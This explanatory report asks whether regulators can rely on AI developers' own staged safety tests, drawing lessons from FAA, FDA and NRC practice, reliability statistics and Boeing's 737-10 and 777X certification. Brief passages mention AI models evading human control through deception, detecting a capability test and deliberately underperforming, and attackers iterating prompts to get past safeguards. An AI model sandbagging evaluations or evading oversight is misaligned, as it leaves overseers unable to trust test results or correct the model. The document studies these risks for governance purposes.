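# Can regulators rely on AI developers' own staged safety tests? Evidence from aviation, medical devices and nuclear power

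## What does it mean for a regulator to rely on a developer's own tests?

In the United States, a federal agency must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, a replacement heart valve before it goes on sale and a new design of nuclear reactor before it starts up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors. These agencies rarely run the main safety tests themselves. The company seeking approval (the applicant) runs them and submits test evidence, meaning the results and the methods and records behind them. An agency relies on this evidence when it uses it as a ground for its own decision.

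This arrangement is practical because the applicant knows the product best and already has the rigs, laboratories and test pilots. Under the current US aviation rule, *Inspection and tests* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), each applicant must make all the inspections and tests necessary to determine compliance, and the FAA may make any test of its own. The agency could not do the work alone. In *Type Certification* (2023), the order its certification staff follow, the FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its involvement to "a small fraction of the whole".

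The applicant runs the tests and also gains from passing them. This can influence the results even if it falsifies nothing, because it chooses which conditions to test, when to stop, and how to describe an ambiguous result. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in much the same position. They have the models and the computing power to test them, and a bad result may delay a product they want to sell.

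### Testing, finding and permitting

Running a test, making a finding and permitting release are three separate roles, though discussion of companies that "test their own products" often treats them as one. A finding is the formal judgment that the evidence meets a requirement. All three roles appear in a US aviation rule reprinted in training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. The applicant submits the design, test reports and computations. If the FAA examines them and finds that the product meets the applicable requirements, the applicant has a right to a type certificate, which is the approval of the design. Because the certificate follows almost automatically from the finding, whoever makes the finding has most of the power over release.

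The FAA's order also puts a step, which it calls showing compliance, between the test and the finding. Suppose a helicopter maker wants to reuse a part from an older, certified model. The old test data remain valid, but the maker still has to show that the data prove what the new design requires, and they may not be adequate for that. A regulator therefore has to judge both the test and the argument based on it, because the argument can be unsound even when the test is sound.

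Other sectors divide the roles differently. For the riskiest medical devices, the FDA both makes the finding and permits the sale; FDA's *PMA Approvals* likens the approval to a private licence. The NRC separates approval of a reactor design from permission to use it. Under NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*, certification is independent of any application to build or operate a plant, so a vendor can hold a certified design even if no one has permission to operate the reactor.

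The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles before sale, as it explains in a notice of interpretation (NHTSA, 2020). The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and must exercise reasonable care in doing so. This is self-certification, which differs from a company running tests and someone else making a decision based on the results.

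| Product | Who runs the main tests | Who makes the finding | Who permits release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design (US) | Manufacturer | FAA, or a delegate acting for it | FAA |
| High-risk medical device (US) | Manufacturer | FDA | FDA |
| Reactor design (US) | Vendor or its contractors | NRC | NRC, in a separate decision to allow construction or operation |
| Car (US) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | No prior permission needed |
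| Frontier AI model (most countries) | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Developer, if anyone | Developer |

### How closely the regulator checks

Reliance comes in degrees. At the lightest, the regulator accepts a declaration in place of test data. The FDA recognises certain industry standards, such as those for a device's materials or packaging, and a manufacturer may declare that its device conforms to one of them without sending in the data. Under FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), the device must meet every requirement of the standard without deviation, and the manufacturer must keep the records. The FDA may ask for the data at any time, and falsifying a declaration is a prohibited act. A declaration usually satisfies only part of an application. The FDA also reports that some applicants cite a version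 of a standard that it does not recognise, or a standard that does not apply to the device. These mistakes suggest that a declaration is most useful where the standard is settled and clearly covers the product.

The next kind of reliance is reviewing the developer's report. An application for premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market, contains laboratory studies on matters such as toxicology and wear. It also contains clinical studies, including their protocols, adverse reactions, device failures and tabulated data from every subject. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* mentions problems that the agency has observed in how applicants design studies, conduct them and draw conclusions. A competent reader can catch many of these problems on paper, but cannot easily catch something that happened during the test and that the report doesn't mention.

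Witnessing and auditing partly close that gap. In witnessing, the regulator or its agent attends while the company runs the test. An FAA witness checks that the company follows a test plan the agency has already approved and that the instruments appear to be capturing valid data. If the test is long, the witness attends at least the most critical portions. The witness then signs a record of the results. NRC's *Design Certification Testing Inspection* similarly directs inspectors to confirm, among other things, the starting conditions, acceptance criteria, instrument calibration and handling of unexpected events, and it budgets 240 hours of direct inspection. Where inspectors cannot attend, they review the test documents instead. In an audit, the regulator checks the records after the test. According to FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring General Information*, the agency audits the clinical data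 in premarket approval applications, ordinarily before it approves them.

A witness can confirm that the company ran the test as planned, but witnessing won't fix a badly chosen test. That is why approval of the plan matters so much. The FAA expects a test plan to give a step-by-step procedure with pass and fail criteria, and to arrive early enough for its staff to review it before the test begins.

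The most demanding check is a confirmatory test, which the regulator runs or commissions to check the applicant's result by repeating the test. In aviation, the company normally flies its test programme first and submits the results, and the FAA then chooses which of them to repeat in its own flight tests. The FAA uses this sample to validate all of the company's flight test data. If the repeated results agree with the company's, the agency has more reason to believe the results it did not repeat. NHTSA also repeats tests, but after release, typically by buying new cars that the manufacturer has already certified.

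A regulator can repeat a developer's test only if it has a test that fits the product, and it may not have one for a new kind of product. NHTSA's test procedure for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel in precise movements. Google asked about a vehicle without a steering wheel, and in 2016 the agency answered that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle that the agency had no means of testing. NHTSA reversed this in 2020, deciding that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care could certify such a vehicle even if the agency could not run its own procedure. The change spared manufacturers of new designs a long wait for new rules or an exemption, but it also meant that the regulator might have to rely most on the manufacturer's word for the least familiar vehicles.

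However closely a regulator checks a test, the result is evidence only about the article tested. Conformity means that this article matches the design the company will release. For an AI system, it would mean that the model version tested matches the version released to users. Under the eCFR rule, unless the FAA authorises otherwise, an applicant may not change an aircraft between showing that it conforms to the design and presenting it to the FAA for test. The applicant checks every test article in full and signs a statement of conformity, and FAA inspectors then verify the features that could affect the result. The FDA recommends that most testing use the final finished device, including its packaging and sterilisation, and asks applicants to justify any difference that might affect performance. Reactor vendors often cannot do this because they test scaled models or single components. NRC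 inspectors therefore have to evaluate the differences between the test and real service conditions, which is harder than comparing a part with its drawing.

The order of events also matters. A hold point is a stage that may not begin until a named party has accepted the results of the previous stage. Without hold points, a bad result at one stage need not stop the next. NRC inspectors confirm that the company completed the mandatory hold points in its test procedure. The FAA has comparable barriers. Its conformity inspection must succeed before certification tests on the ground or in the air, and each of the applicant's own tests must normally succeed before FAA pilots repeat it.

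### Who may make the finding

In the simplest arrangement, the regulator's own staff make the finding. The FAA does this for some findings. Its staff must be directly involved when a decision is critical to the product's safety, and always when the agency has to write special conditions for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. But once the project team has identified the findings that need the FAA, it should treat the rest as suitable for delegation.

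A regulator delegates when it authorises people inside or outside the company to make findings on the regulator's behalf. US officials have used private persons to examine aircraft since at least 1927. The FAA (2005) created the present scheme for organisations, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), by a rule issued under a statute that lets it delegate to "a qualified private person". The company holds the authorisation, and a unit of at least two people within it makes the findings. In law, the unit's members represent the FAA's Administrator. They act independently of their employer when they perform a delegated function, and the Administrator may withdraw the authority at any time and for any reason.

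On this basis the FAA maintained that the scheme did not introduce self-certification, and said that in its experience delegated organisations' approvals were as good as its own. Fourteen of the 36 commenters on the proposal opposed it in general, including an air traffic controllers' union, and more than one argued that the agency should hire more inspectors instead. The FAA's legal point was reasonable, since a delegate exercises public authority that the agency can take back. But the manufacturer still pays the delegate's salary, and that objection became much harder to dismiss after the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

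The FAA keeps a check on its delegates. Its managers sort delegated findings into those they will accept without further review and those they may review. The order instructs staff not to tell the applicant or the delegates which are which, so delegates cannot count on careless work going unreviewed.

A third possibility is a private certifier, an independent body that judges the product against a standard under its own name. None of the three agencies offers a pure example. The 2005 rule opened ODA to firms of consulting engineers with no aircraft to sell, but such a firm would still act for the FAA. A device manufacturer may use an outside laboratory or certification body to support a declaration of conformity, but the FDA still decides on the application. Some evidence also suggests that private certification tends to develop late. In early 2023 the CDEI, a UK government body working on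 AI assurance, interviewed experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because standards and methods of assessment have to develop first. Interviews of this kind are not strong evidence, but the reasoning is sound.

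### What is at stake, in the older sectors and in AI

The FAA approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and manufacturers then build many copies, so one design error can endanger every copy and everyone on board. The FDA's premarket approval covers Class III devices, which include those that support or sustain life. Approval depends on sound scientific evidence that the device is safe and works as intended, but if reviewers miss a fault, thousands of patients may already have the device inside them before anyone notices. The NRC certifies a reactor design for 15 years at a time. If the safety systems do not work as the tests suggested, an accident could release radioactive material well beyond the site. In each case, an approval affects far more people than any test did, and some of the harm is irreversible.

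Frontier AI raises a similar concern. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They wrote "could" deliberately, because dangerous capabilities may appear without anyone planning them. Precautions therefore have to begin before anyone knows whether a given model has them. An AI developer tests its model partly to find out what it can do, whereas an aircraft maker sets out to build a machine with known functions.

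Developers look for such capabilities through staged pre-release evaluation, which tests a model in successive steps from training through internal use and limited access to general release. An aircraft also advances in stages, from ground tests to passenger service, but only after the FAA has accepted specific results against specific rules. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether a model moves forward, using thresholds they chose.

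Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They proposed risk assessments before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts and, as one option, a government licence to deploy a frontier model. They also acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was not yet precise enough for regulatory use. This is a significant obstacle because a finding is a judgment that evidence meets a requirement, and a regulator cannot make one until somebody has written the requirement.

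Most governments still do not approve AI models before release, though some can now legally require developers to provide information. The question of whether a regulator could rely on a developer's staged tests is therefore partly about a system that does not yet exist. Developers already use these tests to decide what to release, but in most countries no public official is responsible for judging the results, and no release has to wait for an official judgment.

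## How much can a test show about a rare catastrophe?

A company can test its product honestly and competently and still learn very little about an accident that should happen no more than once in a billion hours. A clean test record shows that failures are uncommon, but how low a failure rate it can show depends on how much testing the company did.

Suppose a product fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

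p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this upper limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without failure give a limit of 2.95%, and a thousand give 0.299%. For a product that runs continuously, hours replace trials, so T hours without failure give a limit of about 3/T failures per hour.

This is a 95% limit, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish a perfect product from one that fails slightly less often than the limit.

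### Targets that no test can reach

The FAA classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on airliner systems, each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

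The one-in-a-billion figure is based on fairly rough assumptions. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that all such hazards together should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or once in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and cautions that these numbers are not accident-rate goals.

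The target is still reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system meeting it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

Nuclear regulators use a different unit, the reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year. According to NRC (1997), the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed a subsidiary objective in 1987 of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The agency's safety goal policy did not itself set a number for core damage. The committee later asked the NRC to make the objective a fundamental goal, and the staff recommended deferring the question.

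| Event | Target | Failure-free experience needed for a 95% limit at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Major aircraft failure condition (significantly reduces safety margins) | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years for one aircraft |
| Hazardous aircraft failure condition (may kill or seriously injure a few people) | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure condition | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |
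| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years, or 300 years for 100 reactors |

### Why software makes this harder

Software does not wear out, but it fails when an input happens to reach a fault that was there from the start. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a target for flight computers of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's figure. A single unit that just met the target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

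Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward does not avoid the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The times are so long because the bugs that cause failures most often are found first, leaving the rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long test.

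The 3/n bound also doesn't show how long the product will go on working, which is probably what a regulator would most like to know. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and watches the product run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that the product will survive a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving the next thousand, one chance in eleven of surviving the next ten thousand, and about one in a thousand of surviving the next million.

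Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers always know something about a new product before testing it, but found that confidence in very high reliability would then have to come almost entirely from that prior knowledge. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a product has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it before the test began. Standards writers have not solved this problem either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

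### What regulators add to tests

Aviation and nuclear regulators therefore ask for an argument that relies only partly on tests. Companies usually break the catastrophe into smaller events that are common enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two hydraulic pumps fail in the same hour, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer can check that rate by running 300 pumps for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the target.

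Nobody has measured that last figure, and it depends on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as contaminated fluid or a repeated maintenance mistake. Both pumps then fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times worse than the target, but the pump tests would probably give the same results. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is the main weakness of redundancy.

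Aviation and nuclear regulators account for the possibility that several safeguards will fail together. The FAA requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and it treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. It also expects studies of what might disable several systems at once, such as a burst tyre or an error in a shared specification. When a nuclear plant's operator proposes a change to its licensing basis, the NRC requires the operator to also judge qualitatively whether the change weakens any existing defence, because the plant's risk models cover only some types of common-cause failure.

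Redundancy is weakest against design mistakes, because copies of the same program contain the same bugs. Some engineers proposed having separate teams each write a version of the program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculated that three versions, each failing once in a million runs, would together fail about once in 100 million hours if their errors were independent. Without independence, the hourly chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs each and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

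Engineers use fault analysis to look for possible failures before they happen. They start with a broken part and work out its effects, or start with an accident and trace back what could cause it. Nuclear engineers extend this into probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency of whole sequences of events leading to core damage. Analysts can use these methods to find dangers that no test would have revealed, but they can't assign a probability to something they never thought of. The FAA warns that an analysis that starts from individual components typically identifies only the dominant ways they fail.

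Companies use models to extend the evidence to conditions that are too dangerous or expensive to test. They validate the models against experiments, including scaled ones for reactors, but a model may still be wrong outside the range of those experiments. The FAA advises that any analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques, and that applicants should add extra conservatism where they can't validate an important one of these. Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. The agency does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so an analysis may assume the crew will respond successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. If the crew does not respond as expected, the calculated probability may be badly wrong.

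Safety margins protect against some of these errors. An engineer who is unsure of the load on a beam can make the beam stronger than the calculation requires. This works because stress on a beam can be measured and a small increase in stress usually does only a little more harm. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software normally lacks both of these properties. It can handle a huge number of inputs correctly and then fail on an unremarkable combination of them.

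Finally, regulators look at how the company developed the product. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets applicants use development assurance instead. This is a planned set of checks that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. Development assurance is sensible but gives limited statistical support. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that all n products of a development method have met their targets. That observer should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

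The best argument for combining these methods is that it seems to have worked. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. That record is much stronger evidence for a new design that closely resembles earlier ones than for a product without close predecessors. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. At the time, UK nuclear guidelines did not allow claims that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and separate safety systems had to provide any further reliability needed. A test of about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and such a test is feasible for some systems.

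### When someone is trying to cause the failure

The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether people can misuse an AI model. If testers make 1,000 attempts to obtain forbidden help and none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%. If people then make a million similar attempts on the released model, the test result is consistent with as many as 3,000 successes. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a success.

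AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many attempts quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that fast testing could make even extreme targets measurable for a system that received very few inputs in normal use. But they warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. With an AI model, someone has to judge whether an answer would really have helped to make a weapon. If the judge misses half the successes, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

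The attempts may also be less independent than they appear. If the 1,000 attempts consist of 20 basic requests, each reworded 50 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the testers have only 20 independent trials. The upper limit is then 14%.

A larger problem is that the bound assumes real attempts and tested ones are random draws from the same pool. This is reasonable for lightning, because where it strikes doesn't depend on which part of an aircraft is weakest. The FAA's definition of external events includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. A person who wants to misuse an AI model, however, will change the request after each refusal and keep whatever seems to work.

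Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing every such prompt. An attacker whose software tries 300,000 prompts has a 95% chance of finding one, and can then reuse it or publish it. The average success rate before the discovery is therefore almost no guide to the rate afterwards. A more useful measure is how much skill, time and money it takes to find an attack that works. Testers can investigate this by searching for attacks themselves, but finding none shows only that those testers couldn't find one with the methods and time they had. No formula like 3/n can turn that result into an upper limit on a more capable attacker's chance of success.

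Breaking the accident into measurable parts is also harder for AI. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) noted that nuclear risk assessment deals with a limited set of ways to damage a reactor core, while the risks from AI are much broader and vaguer. Karnofsky added that the systems causing most concern were hypothetical future ones, with no incidents to study and no statistics from which to estimate frequency. An analyst can still draw a diagram of how an AI-assisted attack might unfold, but the probabilities on it would mostly be guesses.

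### Whether it can, and how often it does

A failure-rate test measures how often something goes wrong in expected use, so testers should sample the conditions that users will meet. A dangerous-capability test shows whether a model can do a particular harmful thing at all, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers should therefore remove the model's safeguards and give it every advantage that a determined attacker could provide, including good instructions, software tools and repeated attempts.

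A 1% success rate might be tolerable in a failure-rate test if each success did little harm, but one clear success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task. Someone who can recognise a good answer may keep trying, and at 1% per independent attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one.

A sound finding that a model lacks a capability would be very valuable, because misuse that requires the capability would then fail however many people attempted it. But this is hard to establish. The model may have failed the test because the testers wrote poor instructions or withheld a useful tool, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability. Someone may also give the model the missing tool or train it further after release.

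In many aircraft tests, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can do something, such as climb after an engine fails, so it can't pass through lack of effort. In a dangerous-capability test, the reassuring result is that the model fails at the task, and a developer can get that result by not trying very hard. A regulator would therefore need to see how hard the testers tried, including what tools they gave the model, how many attempts they made and what they changed after the first attempts failed.

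## How does the FAA turn a manufacturer's flight tests into its own finding?

After a manufacturer has flight-tested a new airliner, the FAA has to decide which results to accept from written reports, which flights its own staff should join, and whether all the evidence justifies a type certificate.

### From the rules to the official flights

The process begins with the certification basis, which is the set of requirements the design must meet. Changing the basis can change what the tests have to show. According to Boeing's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), for example, the company has agreed with the US Air Force to move the VC-25B, the next presidential aircraft, from an FAA certification basis to a military one. The manufacturer also needs a means of compliance for each requirement, which may be a flight test, a laboratory test, a calculation or an inspection. Manufacturers use flight tests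 to establish take-off distance, but rely mostly on analysis to show that a design meets the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures.

| Stage | What the company does | What the FAA or its delegate does |
|---|---|---|
| Certification basis and means of compliance | Proposes how it will show that it meets each requirement | Agrees the requirements and the methods |
| Test plan | Writes the procedure and the pass criteria | Approves the plan |
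| Conformity | Checks the test aircraft and signs a statement | Inspects the features that could affect the result |
| Company flight tests | Flies the tests and reports the results | Reviews the results and chooses what to witness or fly again |
| Type Inspection Authorization | Supplies its results and the supporting analysis | Authorises official flights with its own pilots and engineers |
| Certification flights | Provides the aircraft and its crew | Takes part and evaluates the aircraft |
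| Finding | Submits the remaining documents and its statement of compliance | Decides whether the evidence meets each requirement |

The burden of proof stays with the company throughout. Under 14 CFR 21.20, the company must show that it complies with the applicable requirements, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify in a statement that it has complied. Section 21.33 requires it to run the tests, and section 21.35, the flight test rule, requires it to give the FAA a report of its own test flights before the official ones begin.

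Type Inspection Authorization (TIA) separates the manufacturer's own test flights from certification flights. Once the FAA grants it, the agency's pilots and engineers can take part in certification flights and evaluate whether the aircraft meets the airworthiness requirements, as Military Aerospace's *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service* explains. TIA is therefore a hold point, and it lets the FAA look at the company's results before putting its own staff on board.

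Flights outside an authorization can still be useful to the manufacturer. In Boeing's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Jay Malave, described "dry run" flight tests of the 777X, a new long-haul airliner. The FAA gave no certification credit for these flights, so they didn't count towards its finding, but Boeing used the data to reduce the technical risk in the official tests.

Rehearsals of this kind make an official pass less surprising. If the aircraft failed a rehearsal and Boeing then corrected the design, the rehearsal served its purpose. But if a company repeated a borderline test until it got a good result, the official flight would make the aircraft look better than it is. An FAA pilot on the final flight can't tell which of these happened, so the agency also needs the records of the earlier attempts.

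Much of the work behind a finding happens after the test flights. In mid-July 2026, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) put certification flight testing of the 737-10, the largest 737 MAX, at 98% complete after 972 flights and about 2,060 hours. Boeing still had to finish assessing how the aircraft's systems might fail and reviewing whether its engineers had followed the planned checks for design errors. It flew the last test by the end of July. Regulators were still evaluating the documents in mid-September, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026). The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October, as Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reported, almost three months after the last test flight.

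### How a unit inside the company makes findings

The company's ODA unit, whose members act for the FAA, makes many of these findings in place of FAA staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* sets two conditions for creating such a unit. The company must have enough qualified people, facilities and experience for the functions it wants to perform, and there must be a need to delegate them.

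The FAA sets out its current ODA procedures in Order 8100.15C and explains them in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026). It wrote the FAQ for a new type of ODA that certifies pilots and other aviation personnel, but much of the document describes the whole programme. The FAA calls delegation a privilege, not a right. When deciding whether it needs a particular ODA, the agency considers its workload with the company and whether it has the staff to manage the authorization. A shortage of FAA staff is therefore a reason to delegate, but it can also be a reason to refuse, because the agency has to supervise whatever it delegates.

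The FAA controls the unit mainly through a procedures manual, which the agency must approve before it issues the authorization. The manual lists the only functions the unit may perform and the limits on them. The unit cannot add functions on its own judgment, even partway through a project. The manual also covers how the unit works, what training its members need, what records they keep and how the company will audit them.

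The company appoints the unit's members, who may include engineers, test pilots and inspectors, following a procedure in the manual. For most new ODAs, FAA staff review the choice of members who have not already served as FAA delegates. The agency expects to stop these reviews after two years if there are no problems, but this two-year arrangement does not apply to units that certify aircraft designs. Depending on the manual, members can find that a design complies with a requirement, determine that a test article conforms to the design, and issue certain certificates and approvals.

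The FAA makes some findings itself. The unit can finish its own share of the work first, but no unit member may issue a certificate or other approval until the FAA has made its findings.

The matters that go to FAA staff include any novel feature that needs special conditions, but fewer features may soon need them. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to modernise its rules for large aircraft and their engines. According to the FAA's *Notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM); Extension of comment period*, the change would reduce the number of special conditions and exemptions, and should cut the cost and time of certification while maintaining or increasing safety. If the new rules cover features that now need special conditions, fewer features will automatically go to FAA staff, and the agency could delegate more of the findings on them.

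The FAA continues to supervise the company after approving the manual. It may inspect the company's facilities, products, procedures and records at any time and for any reason. The company must keep the data behind each design approval for as long as the authorization lasts, so that an FAA engineer can see what a unit member relied on. The agency sets a minimum amount of surveillance based on the company's past performance, its complexity and the safety impact of its products. FAA staff also observe unit members at work. The authorization comes up for renewal every two to five years. If a change in staff, resources or organisation may affect the unit's ability to perform a function, its members must stop performing that function until the FAA approves the change.

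Conflicts of interest are harder to supervise. The company must ensure that no other duties or interference affect the members' work for the FAA, and its senior managers sign a memorandum promising to act in the public interest in aviation safety. Members are trained on interference and must report it to the unit's administrator or the FAA. But a member who reports interference may be accusing people who have power over their career, and unspoken pressure will not appear in any record.

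The FAA's strongest sanction is to withdraw the authority it has delegated. It withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual aircraft are fit to fly. In the third quarter of 2025, Boeing reported that the FAA would again let it issue them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In July 2026, the agency extended this to every aircraft of both types. Returning the authority in stages let the FAA see how Boeing used it on some aircraft before restoring it for the rest.

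### Staged testing of the 777X

The 777X has a larger composite wing with folding tips and two GE Aerospace GE9X engines. Its first version, the 777-9, can carry more than 400 passengers. Boeing plans to deliver the first one in 2027, seven years behind its original schedule. The FAA has split the certification flights into phases and grants a separate TIA for each.

Boeing received approval for the second phase in early 2025 and expected approval for the next major phase in the third quarter. The FAA did not give that approval, because it and Boeing were still working through the analysis needed to support it. By then the test aircraft had flown more than 4,000 hours, which Boeing said was more than double the total for a typical programme. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, reported no major technical issues with the airframe or the engine.

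More flying could not have replaced the missing analysis. Even if nothing serious had gone wrong in 4,000 hours, that record would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 1,300 hours, by the 3/T formula.

In March 2026 the FAA approved phase 4A, which Boeing's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) described as a smaller package of tests in natural ice. The agency approved phase 4B in June, which allowed the largest remaining part of the flight tests to begin.

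Some June reports went further. The Dutch aviation news site Up in the Sky wrote that Boeing had already completed the 4B flights, apparently on the basis of an interview Ortberg gave to Aviation Week. This was almost certainly a mistake. Boeing (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that the 777X had received approval "to begin" certification flight testing under 4B. The progress figures also fit approval to begin much better than completion. Boeing had completed half of the planned certification testing by mid-July and only a little over 55% by 28 July.

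Two kinds of authorization remained in July, TIA 5 and one for ETOPS (extended operations), the rules for flying a twin-engine aircraft on routes far from an airport where it could land in an emergency. Airlines need ETOPS approval to fly the 777-9 on many of the long routes they bought it for. Ortberg has ruled out delivering any 777-9s until ETOPS certification is complete. According to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026), the aircraft that will fly the ETOPS tests and the tests of general function and reliability first flew in late July.

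By then a problem with the engine was threatening the schedule. Ortberg had reported no major issues on one quarterly call, but on the next, Boeing disclosed that an inspection had found a possible durability problem. Aviation A2Z's *Boeing targets 777-9 and new 737 MAX variant deliveries in 2027* (2026) identified it as a crack in a part called the mid seal, found when a flight-test engine went in for maintenance. The FAA had certified the engine in September 2020. GE had also completed the engine's own ETOPS testing with the FAA, according to CAPA's *GE Aerospace CFO reports 'huge degree of confidence' in redesigned GE9X mid-seal*, a brief from an aviation data company.

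The engine with the crack had met the certification requirements, but meeting them did not show how every part would wear. Someone had to take the engine apart after use to find that out. A regulator that looked only at flight results could have missed the problem, because a worn seal may not affect how the aircraft flies until it fails.

GE redesigned the seal and, according to dpa-AFX's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026), delivered the first improved units in August. But the FAA still had to certify the new part. According to CAPA's *GE Aerospace expecting FAA certification for engines with upgraded mid-seal*, Boeing said approval to begin the ETOPS flights was on hold until the certification plan for the seal was complete. GE expected certification by the end of 2026. On 16 September, Ortberg warned that some of the 777X's tests might run into 2027. The next day, GE's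 finance chief, Rahul Ghai, was confident that the seal would not delay the aircraft's entry into service, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*.

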